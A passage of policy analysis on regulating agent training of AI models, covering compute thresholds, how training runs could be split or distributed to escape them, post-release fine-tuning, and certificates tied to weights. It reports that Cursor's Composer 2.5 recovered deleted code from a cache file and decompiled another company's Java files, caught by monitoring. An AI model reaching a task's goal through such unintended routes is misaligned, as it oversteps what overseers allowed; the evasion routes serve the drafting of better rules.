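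Yang and colleagues also held the transcripts and the scaffold fixed and varied the starting model. The original Qwen model needed about 400 million tokens of transcripts to reach its best score. The model that had learned bug fixing matched that score with about 8 million tokens, or roughly 100 transcripts. A rule that exempted small amounts of agent training could easily exempt a stage as important as this one.

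Most of this 48-fold saving probably came from mid-training, which included agent data, rather than from the reasoning training. Mid-training is a stage of further training on selected text between pretraining and post-training, and the model went through it before any reinforcement learning. Of the roughly 150 billion tokens used in mid-training, about 80 billion were synthetic examples of reasoning and agent interaction (20 billion tokens, used four times). A copy of the model that stopped after mid-training was about as good as the later versions once it had been trained to imitate 200 transcripts.

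Before any training on transcripts, the model with reinforcement learning did worse in the agent scaffold than the version from the stage before. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the workflow's format. After training on all 5,016 transcripts, it kept solving more problems beyond 70 turns, while the agent built on the original model levelled off at around 50 turns.

### DeepSeek's models, from R1 to V4.1

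The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its models to show how the two kinds of training have interacted over time. Its R1 model, from January 2025, is close to the model in the opening example. DeepSeek trained it with imitation, reinforcement learning on reasoning, and preference rewards, with very little reinforcement learning on software tasks. R1 has the same base model as the ordinary chat model V3, so comparing the two holds the base fixed.

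*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 39.2 for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, run in a fixed workflow, it scored 49.2 against 42.0. Although R1 reasoned much better than V3, it was worse at some basic agent skills. The paper reports that it fell short of V3 in function calling (writing a tool request in the exact form that software expects) and in multi-turn tasks.

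Weights & Biases' *DeepSeek V3.1 Benchmark Scores* lists scores of about 45 percent on SWE-bench Verified for both R1-0528, an updated R1, and V3-0324, an updated V3, so the reasoning model had no advantage on that benchmark. V3.1, released in August 2025, reached 66 percent. DeepSeek credited post-training for its better tool use and multi-step work, but V3.1 also combined thinking and non-thinking modes in one model, so the 21-point rise can't be attributed to agent training alone.

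A smaller update, V3.1-Terminus, included further work on coding and search agents. In DeepSeek's own table, SWE-bench Verified rose from 66.0 to 68.4 and BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, rose from 30.0 to 38.5, but the Chinese version of BrowseComp fell from 49.2 to 45.0. Most reasoning scores barely moved, although the score on a very hard set of exam questions rose from 15.9 to 21.7.

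The best-controlled evidence is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 agent tasks for the model, of which 4,417 were general tasks in 1,827 artificial environments, such as planning a trip with a set of database tools. In a side experiment, the company took a checkpoint that had finished imitation training and trained it with reinforcement learning on only these general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks. V3.2-Exp, an earlier model whose agent training covered only code and search, did no better than the checkpoint on those benchmarks. V3.2-Exp had also been through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so it seems that reasoning plus narrow agent training was not enough for general tool use. However, the starting checkpoint already had some agent training, because it had imitated specialist models that DeepSeek had trained as agents.

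Reasoning does help a model that is already an agent. With its thinking mode switched off, V3.2 dropped only from 73.1 to 72.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but from 38.0 to 26.5 percent on MCP-Mark, a tool-use benchmark. DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data only, and it beat the standard model in mathematics. It would have been a good test of whether reasoning training produces an agent, but the report gives no agent scores for it.

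Later models make the question harder to study. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek put agent data into V4's mid-training, so even the base model has seen such data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the September 2026 update raised a software-agent score from 54.4 to 74.2, but GPQA Diamond only from 89.9 to 90.9. This is weak evidence that agent ability grew separately from reasoning, because GPQA had little room left to rise and the model's rating in programming contests also rose, from 3289 to 3471.

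### What the scaffold contributes

A better scaffold can greatly improve an agent without any training. V3.2 scored 51.4 percent on BrowseComp in a plain scaffold. With the same weights, it scored 67.6 percent when the software deleted the record of earlier tool calls each time the model's context (the text it can take in at once) was more than 80 percent full.

Other comparisons show even larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68 to 34 percent and GPT-5 from 46 to 12 percent when a general-purpose scaffold replaced one built for software work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores of 33 and 62.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, depending on how much effort went into getting the best out of the model. Small tests can exaggerate such effects.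 In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on customer-service tasks, but the test had only 15 tasks, and chance alone could produce a swing of about 13 points.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separated the two statistically. He treated each agent's ability as a sum:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pair}}$$

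The last term covers models and scaffolds that work unusually well or badly together. Each term's share is its variance across agents divided by the total of the three variances. Across 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the model's share was 53 percent and the scaffold's was 38. That split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the variances were 5.11 for the model, 0.85 for the scaffold and 0.31 for the last term, so the model's share was 81 percent and the scaffold's was 14. With so few runs, the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model's share was 88 percent and the scaffold's was 8.

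These percentages describe differences between agents, not shares of an agent's ability, because every agent in the data had a working scaffold. Without one, a language model can't edit a file. The HAL gaps are probably larger because they compare a specialized scaffold with a general one. The type of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked across different scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement, and found 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on a set of web tasks (with a wide margin of error).

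Under a tool-only rule, a training declaration cannot cover the scaffold, because anyone with access to a certified model can put it in a better scaffold at any time after certification. An authority that tests models before certifying them should therefore use a strong scaffold and expect its results to go out of date.

### How much comes from agent training

Nobody can give a general percentage for agent training's contribution. Bulut's model share doesn't separate it out, because that figure combines the base model with all its training. DeepSeek's series gives a rough estimate of about a third for one benchmark, where the score rose from 45 percent to V3.1's 66 percent. Other improvements in V3.1 would make the true contribution smaller, and any agent data in the earlier models would make it larger. There is no comparable public evidence for the leading closed models, such as Claude and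 GPT. These experiments also don't isolate preference training on single chat answers, so its effect on agent ability is unknown.

How much a given amount of agent training helps also depends on the training that came before it. A hundred transcripts improved Yang and colleagues' prepared model far more than they improved the original Qwen. A convincing test would take a large modern base model trained on no agent data, give one copy reasoning training and another agent training, and run both in several scaffolds.

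Until someone does this, a drafter can reasonably assume that text-only reasoning training, on a base model without agent data, is a minor route to capable agents. The more realistic problem is a model trained on agent data in mid-training, then with reasoning reinforcement learning, and finally on a few hundred transcripts. Applying the wider wording to every stage from pretraining onward, with no minimum amount of data, would address this.

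## Can one training effort be split into runs that escape the rule?

If a rule covers agent training in any amount, a developer gains nothing by splitting the training up. But many existing and proposed AI rules apply only above some amount of computation, because no authority has the staff to look at every small project. Whether splitting escapes such a rule depends largely on whether the law counts each training run separately or adds up all the computation that went into the model.

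A developer can split one long training run into a series of short ones by saving the training state and resuming later, and the model will be about as good as if training had never stopped. Developers do this for ordinary reasons, such as when a chip fails, a set of tasks has a bug or a better environment becomes available, so a series of short runs is not evidence of evasion.

### Counting by run

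The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, applies its compute limits to each run separately. It bans all runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training runs above 1e23 FLOP, and requires states to report runs above 1e22 FLOP for approval.

The post-training ban mainly targets existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP, and many of these have public weights. The treaty can't stop people from using these models, but it is meant to prevent large modifications to them. It therefore classifies any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

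The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", but doesn't specify where one process ends and the next begins. The definitions, the article on training and the notes to both contain no rule for adding runs together. This omission is strange because the draft addresses the same problem for hardware. Its article on chips forbids states from breaking up a cluster to get under the size limit, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

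The definition can be read as already covering a series of runs, since its examples include "iterative self-play or curriculum training", in which a model passes through several stages. But it can also be read as treating each stage as a process of its own, which is what the developer's lawyer would argue.

### Twelve runs of 9e22 FLOP

Suppose that the fictional tool model, trained with 3e24 FLOP, predates the treaty. Its developer now gives it agentic reinforcement learning in twelve runs of 9e22 FLOP each, with every run starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Each run is 10 percent below the post-training ban. Together they come to

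$$12 \times 9\times10^{22} = 1.08\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This total is nearly eleven times the limit for a post-training run and slightly more than the limit for any run, but no run violates a ban when each is counted separately.

Splitting the training this way would be hard to keep secret, though. Each run is nine times the reporting threshold, so the authority would receive twelve reports, each with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each run in writing, and the authority can request copies of the model, including the finished one. An official who compared the finished model from one run with the starting model of the next would find that they match, and could then add up the FLOP. The draft lets the inspectors refuse to approve the next run, but it doesn't instruct them to check whether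 runs are linked in this way.

*Article IV*, an online version of the same provisions, is riskier in this respect because a run counts as approved if the authority neither responds within 30 days nor gives notice that it needs more time. An overworked office could let all twelve runs through without comparing the reports.

To stay below the reporting threshold as well, the developer would need about 120 runs of 9e21 FLOP. This would be slow because the treaty limits clusters outside monitored facilities to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 1e22 FLOP. At that rate, 120 runs in a row would take about 788 days, or a little over two years. To finish sooner, the developer would have to use several clusters at once or a monitored data centre, where inspectors check what the chips are doing.

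### Counting by model

The European Union counts by model. Under its AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", once its cumulative training computation exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add it up. A model's life begins with its large pretraining run. Everything that the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same model. The provider must estimate the total before pretraining, monitor it throughout the model's life, and notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. (A different company that modifies the model has a separate test, set at a third of the original model's training computation, according to Slaughter and May's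 *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.)

Dividing the work into twelve runs or twelve hundred makes no difference under this system. But the fictional developer wouldn't have to notify anyone, because its total is 3e24 + 1.08e24 = 4.08e24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The Act's threshold is meant to identify the most capable models and is far too high to catch agent training.

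A total is also too imprecise to reveal a missing stage. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. On 4.08e24 FLOP, that is about 1.2e24 FLOP, more than all twelve runs together. A provider who deliberately left them out would be breaking the rules, but an inspector who saw only the total couldn't detect the omission, so a tool-only declaration should list the computation used in each stage.

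The guidelines are fairly detailed about what belongs in the cumulative total:

| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the weights | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the existing weights that the provider builds on or merges | Training a parent model for distillation |
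| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research and failed data experiments whose results the provider discards |

The exclusion for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, matters most for a tool-only rule. Suppose a developer trains one model as an agent, then trains a second to imitate its transcripts. The second model's total includes the compute used to generate private transcripts and train on them, but not the reinforcement learning that gave the first model its skills. This may be sensible for estimating how capable a model is, but a tool-only declaration should name the parent model and describe how its developer trained it.

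### Do rollouts count?

The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name. The provider almost certainly has to count the computation used to generate them toward the cumulative total, since they are private synthetic data. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the computation for all 100 counts.

For models without systemic risk, however, the guidelines count only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is unclear whether this includes rollouts, which are needed for an update but come before the step that changes the weights. Some rollouts never change the weights, such as those in a GRPO group where every attempt succeeds, but they take as much computation to generate as the others.

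The two readings can give very different numbers. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, according to a common approximation that also appears in the guidelines. Generating a token takes about two per parameter. If the samples in the 100-sample example are equally long, generation takes 200 units of computation (100 × 2) and training takes 60 (10 × 6). Counting only the updates would record 60 of the 260 units, or 23 percent.

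Suppose the fictional developer counted only updates when it reported 9e22 FLOP per run. Even if it trained once on every rollout, the total including rollout generation would be 1.2e23, which is over the limit set by the post-training ban. If it kept one rollout in ten, the total would be 3.9e23. The MIRI draft counts the "mathematical operations done" in training, which also leaves it unclear whether generating rollouts counts.

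This currently matters little in the European Union, because the narrower definition mainly helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The guideline for that is 1e23 FLOP, and the fictional model is far above it on either reading. But a legislature that copied the definition into a tool-only rule would create a serious gap. Adding one sentence would close it: "Training computation includes the generation and scoring of every rollout, whether or not the developer used it."

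In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exclusions. They also point out that self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself, relies heavily on the kind of computation used to run a finished model. They expect any fixed definition to encourage designs that comply only technically, so the wording will need frequent revision.

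### Training that gains more than its FLOP suggest

Even an accurate total can understate what the training achieved. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to get more ability from the same computation. It covers the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, the US order that set a threshold of 1e26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the paper's estimates are still useful to anyone drafting a new threshold.

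They didn't want to count all fine-tuning, because most of it is trivial. It usually takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for pretraining, and one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra training that would detectably improve a model. They judged that a model's prediction error has to fall by about 2 percent to stand out from random variation. Using a formula fitted to pretraining runs, in which error falls with roughly the 0.15th power of computation, they calculated

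$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

This means 14.4 percent more computation, which they rounded up to 15. They would count fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training computation, whether in one run or in several added together. For the fictional model, 15 percent is 4.5e23 FLOP. The first five runs together reach exactly that amount, and the sixth takes the total over it.

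Fifteen percent may be a reasonable cutoff for general ability, but it is much too high for agent training, which can make a model better at acting without making it better at predicting text. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining computation greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks. Agent training can take even less. The prepared Kimi-Dev model needed 8 million tokens of transcripts to catch up with the original Qwen. By the six-operations approximation, that training took around 3.5e18 FLOP, which is less than a two-thousandth of the treaty's reporting threshold, so a developer with such a model has no need to split the training to stay under it.

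Reusing an existing model can also save computation. Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss kickstarting, in which trained agents teach a new one that may surpass them, and reincarnation, in which a new agent builds on the training of earlier ones. One kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less computation to match their predecessors, and 2 to 5 times less to surpass them. Pistillo and Villalobos put the general saving at up to tenfold, though the best models in one distillation study they cite saved 60 percent, or a factor of 2.5.

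A developer can also add untrained parameters to a trained model and then train the expanded model. Estimated savings range from 20 to 76 percent, depending on the method.

For both techniques, Pistillo and Villalobos propose lower thresholds. The threshold for a reused model would be ten times lower, and the threshold for an expanded model in the United States would drop from 1e26 FLOP to 5e25, or to 2e25 if regulators wanted to be cautious. These adjustments would be hard to defend in a dispute, because the savings vary widely and most come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. The paper also proposes applying the rule to a student model if its teacher is above the threshold, which is better suited to a tool-only rule. A model that learned from an agent would then need the same declaration as the agent.

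### Finding runs that the developer didn't report

An authority can link reports only if the developer files them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines whether cloud companies could detect a split training effort on their own. In finance, "structuring" means breaking up a large transaction to stay below a reporting limit.

Their method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model. It also assumes that these companies can measure each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code, that they know who their customers are, and that they share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Finally, it assumes that the developer wants a finished model within about 18 months, since a slower project would fall behind the state of the art.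 Cloud companies already collect most of the measurements but only partly share them, which Seferis and Fist regard as mainly a political problem.

The method first sorts jobs by total computation, speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job that is high on all three is classed as training, and a job that is high on one or two is classed as potentially training. For every period of time, the method then adds up the customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs that ran one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. A total or average speed that is too high triggers an inspection. Disguising a job doesn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

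This argument rests on logic rather than experiment. It works well for large jobs run in sequence, where splitting changes only how the work is recorded. Seferis and Fist note that it fails in one case, when simultaneous jobs train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. The argument also relies on adding up jobs by customer, so someone would have to know which customers are linked, and it doesn't cover a developer that owns its chips.

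The method is less practical at the scale of the twelve runs. For a legal limit of 1e26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest watching jobs of 1e24 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the limit, so that the pieces of a split run are still noticed. The same ratio applied to the treaty's post-training ban gives a threshold of 1e21 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about 18 hours. They consider false alarms acceptable because very few customers train frontier models, but a great many customers run 18-hour jobs, so the lower threshold would produce many more false alarms.

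### Training across many small sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models a developer that avoids large data centres. The developer spreads a single run across many sites, each too small to require registration under the MIRI draft, and connects them over the ordinary internet. Newer training methods make this possible by letting each site work alone for a while before sharing a compressed update. In the simulation, the hardware needed to cross 1e24 FLOP costs $1.6 million, rising to $31 million for 1e25 and $3.8 billion for 1e26.

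The higher figures overstate what the developer would get, because a distributed run of 1e26 FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single place with 2.1e25 FLOP. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8e23 FLOP, so the estimate for 1e24 extrapolates by a factor of about 2, and the estimate for 1e26 by a factor of about 200. Still, 1e24 is the scale that matters for the treaty, and an AI company could easily afford $1.6 million.

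Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would catch such a project and recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. Registration should depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because large models need a lot of memory. These measures address hidden training, which is a different problem from a series of openly reported runs. Better counting rules would not help with hidden training, because the authority would not know about the runs.

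### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The evidence in these studies comes mostly from pretraining, and some of it probably doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. During pretraining, chips exchange large amounts of data, which is one of the signs that Seferis and Fist look for. In reinforcement learning, much of the work can be generating rollouts, which looks to a cloud company much like serving users. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips by slow cables so that they can run finished models but not train new ones, but such chips could still produce rollouts for training elsewhere.

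Rollouts can also be generated independently, so dividing the work among sites should be easier than in pretraining. Rahman makes this point about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in general, but the simulation covers only pretraining. Its dollar figures are therefore probably too high for reinforcement learning of the same size, though it is unclear by how much.

Agentic reinforcement learning requires environments, tasks and scoring programs, which somebody has to build or buy. The resulting code and contracts could reveal a project even if its computation is too small or too scattered to notice.

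### A rule that joins the runs

The simplest way to fix the MIRI draft is to make a training run's computation include all computation used to train its starting weights since the treaty took effect, whoever did the training. Each report would include a digital fingerprint of the starting and finished weights, so that officials could match reports automatically. Merged weights would need an additional rule because they have several parents. Similarly, the step transaction doctrine in tax law can treat a planned series of steps as one transaction.

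| Rule | What it adds up | Result for the twelve runs |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Each run separately | Twelve reports; no run exceeds a ban |
| AI Act, as explained by the European Commission | All training by or for the provider | 4.08e24 FLOP, below the threshold of 1e25 |
| Proposal for the revoked US order (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Original training, plus fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent | Fine-tuning counts from the sixth run, but the total is far below 1e26 |
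| Draft treaty with joined runs | All training in the lineage since the treaty took effect | The second run exceeds the post-training ban |

If separate runs count as one, a company that updates an old chatbot with 9e21 FLOP every month would pass 1e23 after a year, even if the updates only taught it recent news. Counting only the last year or two would spare the company, but would also let a developer wait for old runs to drop out of the total.

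A tool-only rule can avoid most of this difficulty by adding up only the stages that meet its definition of agent training. The news updates then wouldn't count, however long they continued. Developers would still have to declare every agentic stage, even the smallest, and the authority could use the running total to decide which models to inspect first.

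## What if reinforcement learning comes after certification or release?

A week after the authority certifies the fictional model, its developer could train it further, and anyone else could too if the weights are public. The European Union's AI Act treats these two cases very differently.

### Later training by the original developer

The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later training as part of the same model, so the provider must update the model's technical documentation, which describes the training process, throughout the model's life. If the fictional developer added agentic reinforcement learning six months after release, it would normally have to add this to the documentation, which the authorities could ask to see.

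A tool-only rule should copy this duty to report but not the definition behind it, which treats all of a provider's versions as one model. That definition is sensible for adding up computation, but it would be a serious mistake for certificates. If the agent-trained version is legally the same model as the chatbot that the authority certified, the old certificate covers it. The rule should therefore limit each certificate to one version while applying the duty to report to the whole lineage.

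The definition also extends a grace period to training done after release. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this date throughout a model's life. A provider could add agent training to one of these models in December 2026 and still have eight months to complete its documentation.

The Act exempts providers from keeping this documentation for models with public weights and a free and open-source licence, unless the models pose systemic risk. The fictional model is far below the threshold for such risk, so its developer could qualify, though it would still have to publish a summary of the training content. Because the exemption requires public weights, it covers many of the models that outsiders can most easily retrain.

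### Later training by someone else

A different company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

Suppose a second company downloads the fictional model and gives it 1e23 FLOP of agentic reinforcement learning. As a share of the original training, that is

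$$\frac{1\times10^{23}}{3\times10^{24}} \approx 3.3\%$$

The threshold is a third of 3e24 FLOP, or 1e24 FLOP, so the company has used a tenth of the compute that would make it a provider. It could do the same eight more times and stay below the threshold.

The result changes if the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold then becomes a third of 1e23, or about 3.3e22 FLOP. The same run uses three times that much compute, so the company becomes a provider.

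| Who does the 1e23 FLOP of agent training | Threshold for becoming a provider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer, or someone acting for it | None, because it already is the provider | Part of the same model; the total rises to 3.1e24 |
| Another company that knows or can estimate the original figure | 1e24 | Not a provider |
| Another company that can do neither | About 3.3e22 | A provider, which must document its modification |

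So a company faces a stricter test if it knows less about the model, and the original developer can relieve it of its duties by publishing one number. The fallback probably won't apply often to open models, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters and then needs only a rough figure for the training data to make an estimate.

Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The authority would need a lineage record to connect this documentation to the original developer's. The passage on modifiers also has no rule for a chain of companies that each add 3 percent.

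The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It adds in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A narrow test is reasonable, since the law would otherwise impose paperwork on thousands of small developers. But agent training needs so little computation that the test is nearly useless for finding it.

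A legislature could measure the change in the model instead. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, compares two approaches. One directly measures differences in a model's abilities or its answers to particular questions, and the other relies on proxies such as computation and data. Direct measurement could catch a small training run with a large effect, but somebody would have to test every modified model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) argues that companies must anticipate which modifications will trigger new duties, and that this is particularly difficult for general-purpose and agentic systems, whose intended purpose is harder to identify.

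The one-third test still appears to stand in December 2026, although the European Commission has committed to reviewing its guidelines when experience or technology requires it. Enforcement has changed more. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. A company that isn't a provider under the one-third test has little reason to expect such a request.

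### Coding agents built on released models

In July 2025 the research project Agentica and the cloud company Together AI released DeepSWE, a coding agent. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it only by reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 software tasks, for six days on 64 H100 chips. The share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved in one attempt rose from about 23 to 42 percent. Alibaba had already given Qwen3-32B some training in tool use.

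At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for the H100, those chips could have done at most 3.3e22 FLOP in six days. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which has about 33 billion parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. That took roughly 7e24 FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The agent training therefore used less than half a percent as much computation as the original training. It would also have stayed under the fallback threshold, because chips in practice run well below their top speed.

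Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is a much larger case. In March 2026 its maker launched Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. Users spotted references to Kimi, and according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, congratulated Cursor and described an authorized commercial partnership. But an authority that relied on the launch announcement would not have known which model Composer 2 was built on.

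According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that closely imitated real sessions in its editor. The model could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered.

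| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, self-reported score | Composer 2, Cursor's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | Not given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain nearly disappears with the self-reported score for Kimi, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to work in Cursor's scaffold. The scores also don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra pretraining. Kimi K2.5 could already do agent work, so this case doesn't show how much training it would take to turn a certified tool into an agent.

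Composer 2 is well over the one-third threshold. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation, and VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* also reports this split. By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times the original computation, or nine times the threshold. It isn't clear how Robinson counted rollouts. But even if only 23 percent of Cursor's computation counted, as in the earlier example with 100 samples, the total would be about 0.7 times the original, still twice the threshold.

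Cursor could still argue that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't apply to Composer. Under the guidelines, a model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks isn't general-purpose, however much computation its training took. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes Cursor as devoting the model's whole capacity to software engineering. The argument isn't very convincing for a model that can run any command and search the web, but a tool-only rule limited to "general-purpose" models would encourage companies to make it.

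Cursor went further in May with Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model starts from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2 and was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total computation at 85 percent, which would be nearly six times the computation used to train the Kimi checkpoint.

The extra training had side effects. In some tasks the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. Once, it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. Another time it decompiled Java files to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools. An authority that had tested only Kimi K2.5 could not have seen this behaviour develop.

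### Hosted reinforcement fine-tuning

A company doesn't need its own chips to do this kind of training, because it can buy reinforcement fine-tuning as a service from a host. The customer supplies tasks and a grader, which is a program or model that scores each attempt. The host generates the rollouts, applies the grader and updates the weights.

OpenAI opened such a service for its o4-mini reasoning model in May 2025. By that October it was running a limited trial with GPT-5, in which customers could train the model to call tools. When the model sees the results of its tool calls and continues, the training is agentic reinforcement learning on a model that the developer has already released. The customer uses the trained version through OpenAI and never receives the weights. Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, works with open-weight models.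 The customer writes the training program, the host runs it on its own chips, and the customer can download the result.

Cursor instead updated Composer 2's weights itself and had Fireworks AI, a hosting company, run the model to produce rollouts. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes to the weights, and the machines producing rollouts loaded them.

It can be hard to decide who modified the model in these arrangements. The European Commission would judge each case separately, and it suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes through an online service. On that view, OpenAI might be responsible for agent training that a customer designed, while a Tinker customer who downloads the weights would be responsible for its own. (Paid contractors raise a similar question.)

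A tool-only rule can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring reports from both the host and the customer. The host would report the base model, the amount of computation, the number of turns per rollout and whether the model called tools. It already has most of this information because it loads the model and bills the customer. The customer would describe the tasks and the grader. If the base model had a tool certificate, the host could refuse agentic jobs until the customer had filed a declaration. Customers would lose some privacy, and small ones might find the paperwork a burden. The rule also wouldn't cover a customer that rents bare chips and runs the training itself, as a project of DeepSWE's size easily could.

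### Tying the certificate to exact weights

An authority could certify a particular file of weights instead of a product name. It would compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes. The certificate would apply only to weights with that fingerprint, so it would not cover the model after any further training. No one would need to establish whether that training was agentic or who had done it.

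The disadvantage is that harmless changes also require a new certificate. A developer would need one after correcting a few rude answers, or after quantizing the model, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper chips. A company that updates its model every two weeks would need 26 certificates a year. Cursor has also trained Composer on real user interactions and served new checkpoints during the training, which would be almost impossible under such a rule.

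Some of this cost is avoidable. The authority needs to certify only the versions that the developer makes available, not every intermediate version from a training run. For quantization, the developer could submit the conversion program, and the authority could run it on the certified weights and check that the result matches the developer's quantized version.

A fingerprint can show that the weights changed, but not how. Customers can't check it when the model runs on the developer's servers, so inspectors would need access to those servers. If the weights are public, a bank or hospital can use the fingerprint to confirm that it has downloaded the certified version. The fingerprint doesn't prevent anyone from training a copy and using it without a certificate.

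### Declaring again after further training

A less burdensome rule would let the certificate remain valid but require a new declaration after any reward-based training. Developers could use ordinary fine-tuning to correct errors and add recent news without filing. They would still have to file often, because preference optimization is a routine part of many updates. A short form for single-answer preference training would keep the burden reasonable.

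However, the term "reward-based" is too narrow. Yang and colleagues turned their bug-fixing model into a capable agent by training it to imitate transcripts, with no reward at that stage. Cursor used another method that the term doesn't cover when it trained Composer 2.5. Where the model had made a mistake in a rollout, Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changed the probabilities of the model's next action, and Cursor trained the model to produce the new probabilities without the hint. Cursor combined this with ordinary reinforcement learning, but a developer that used only the hints could truthfully declare that it had done no reward-based training.

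The trigger should therefore use the wider wording, which covers imitation and comparison as well as reward. The developer should also have to file before deploying the new version, so that the authority has time to object.

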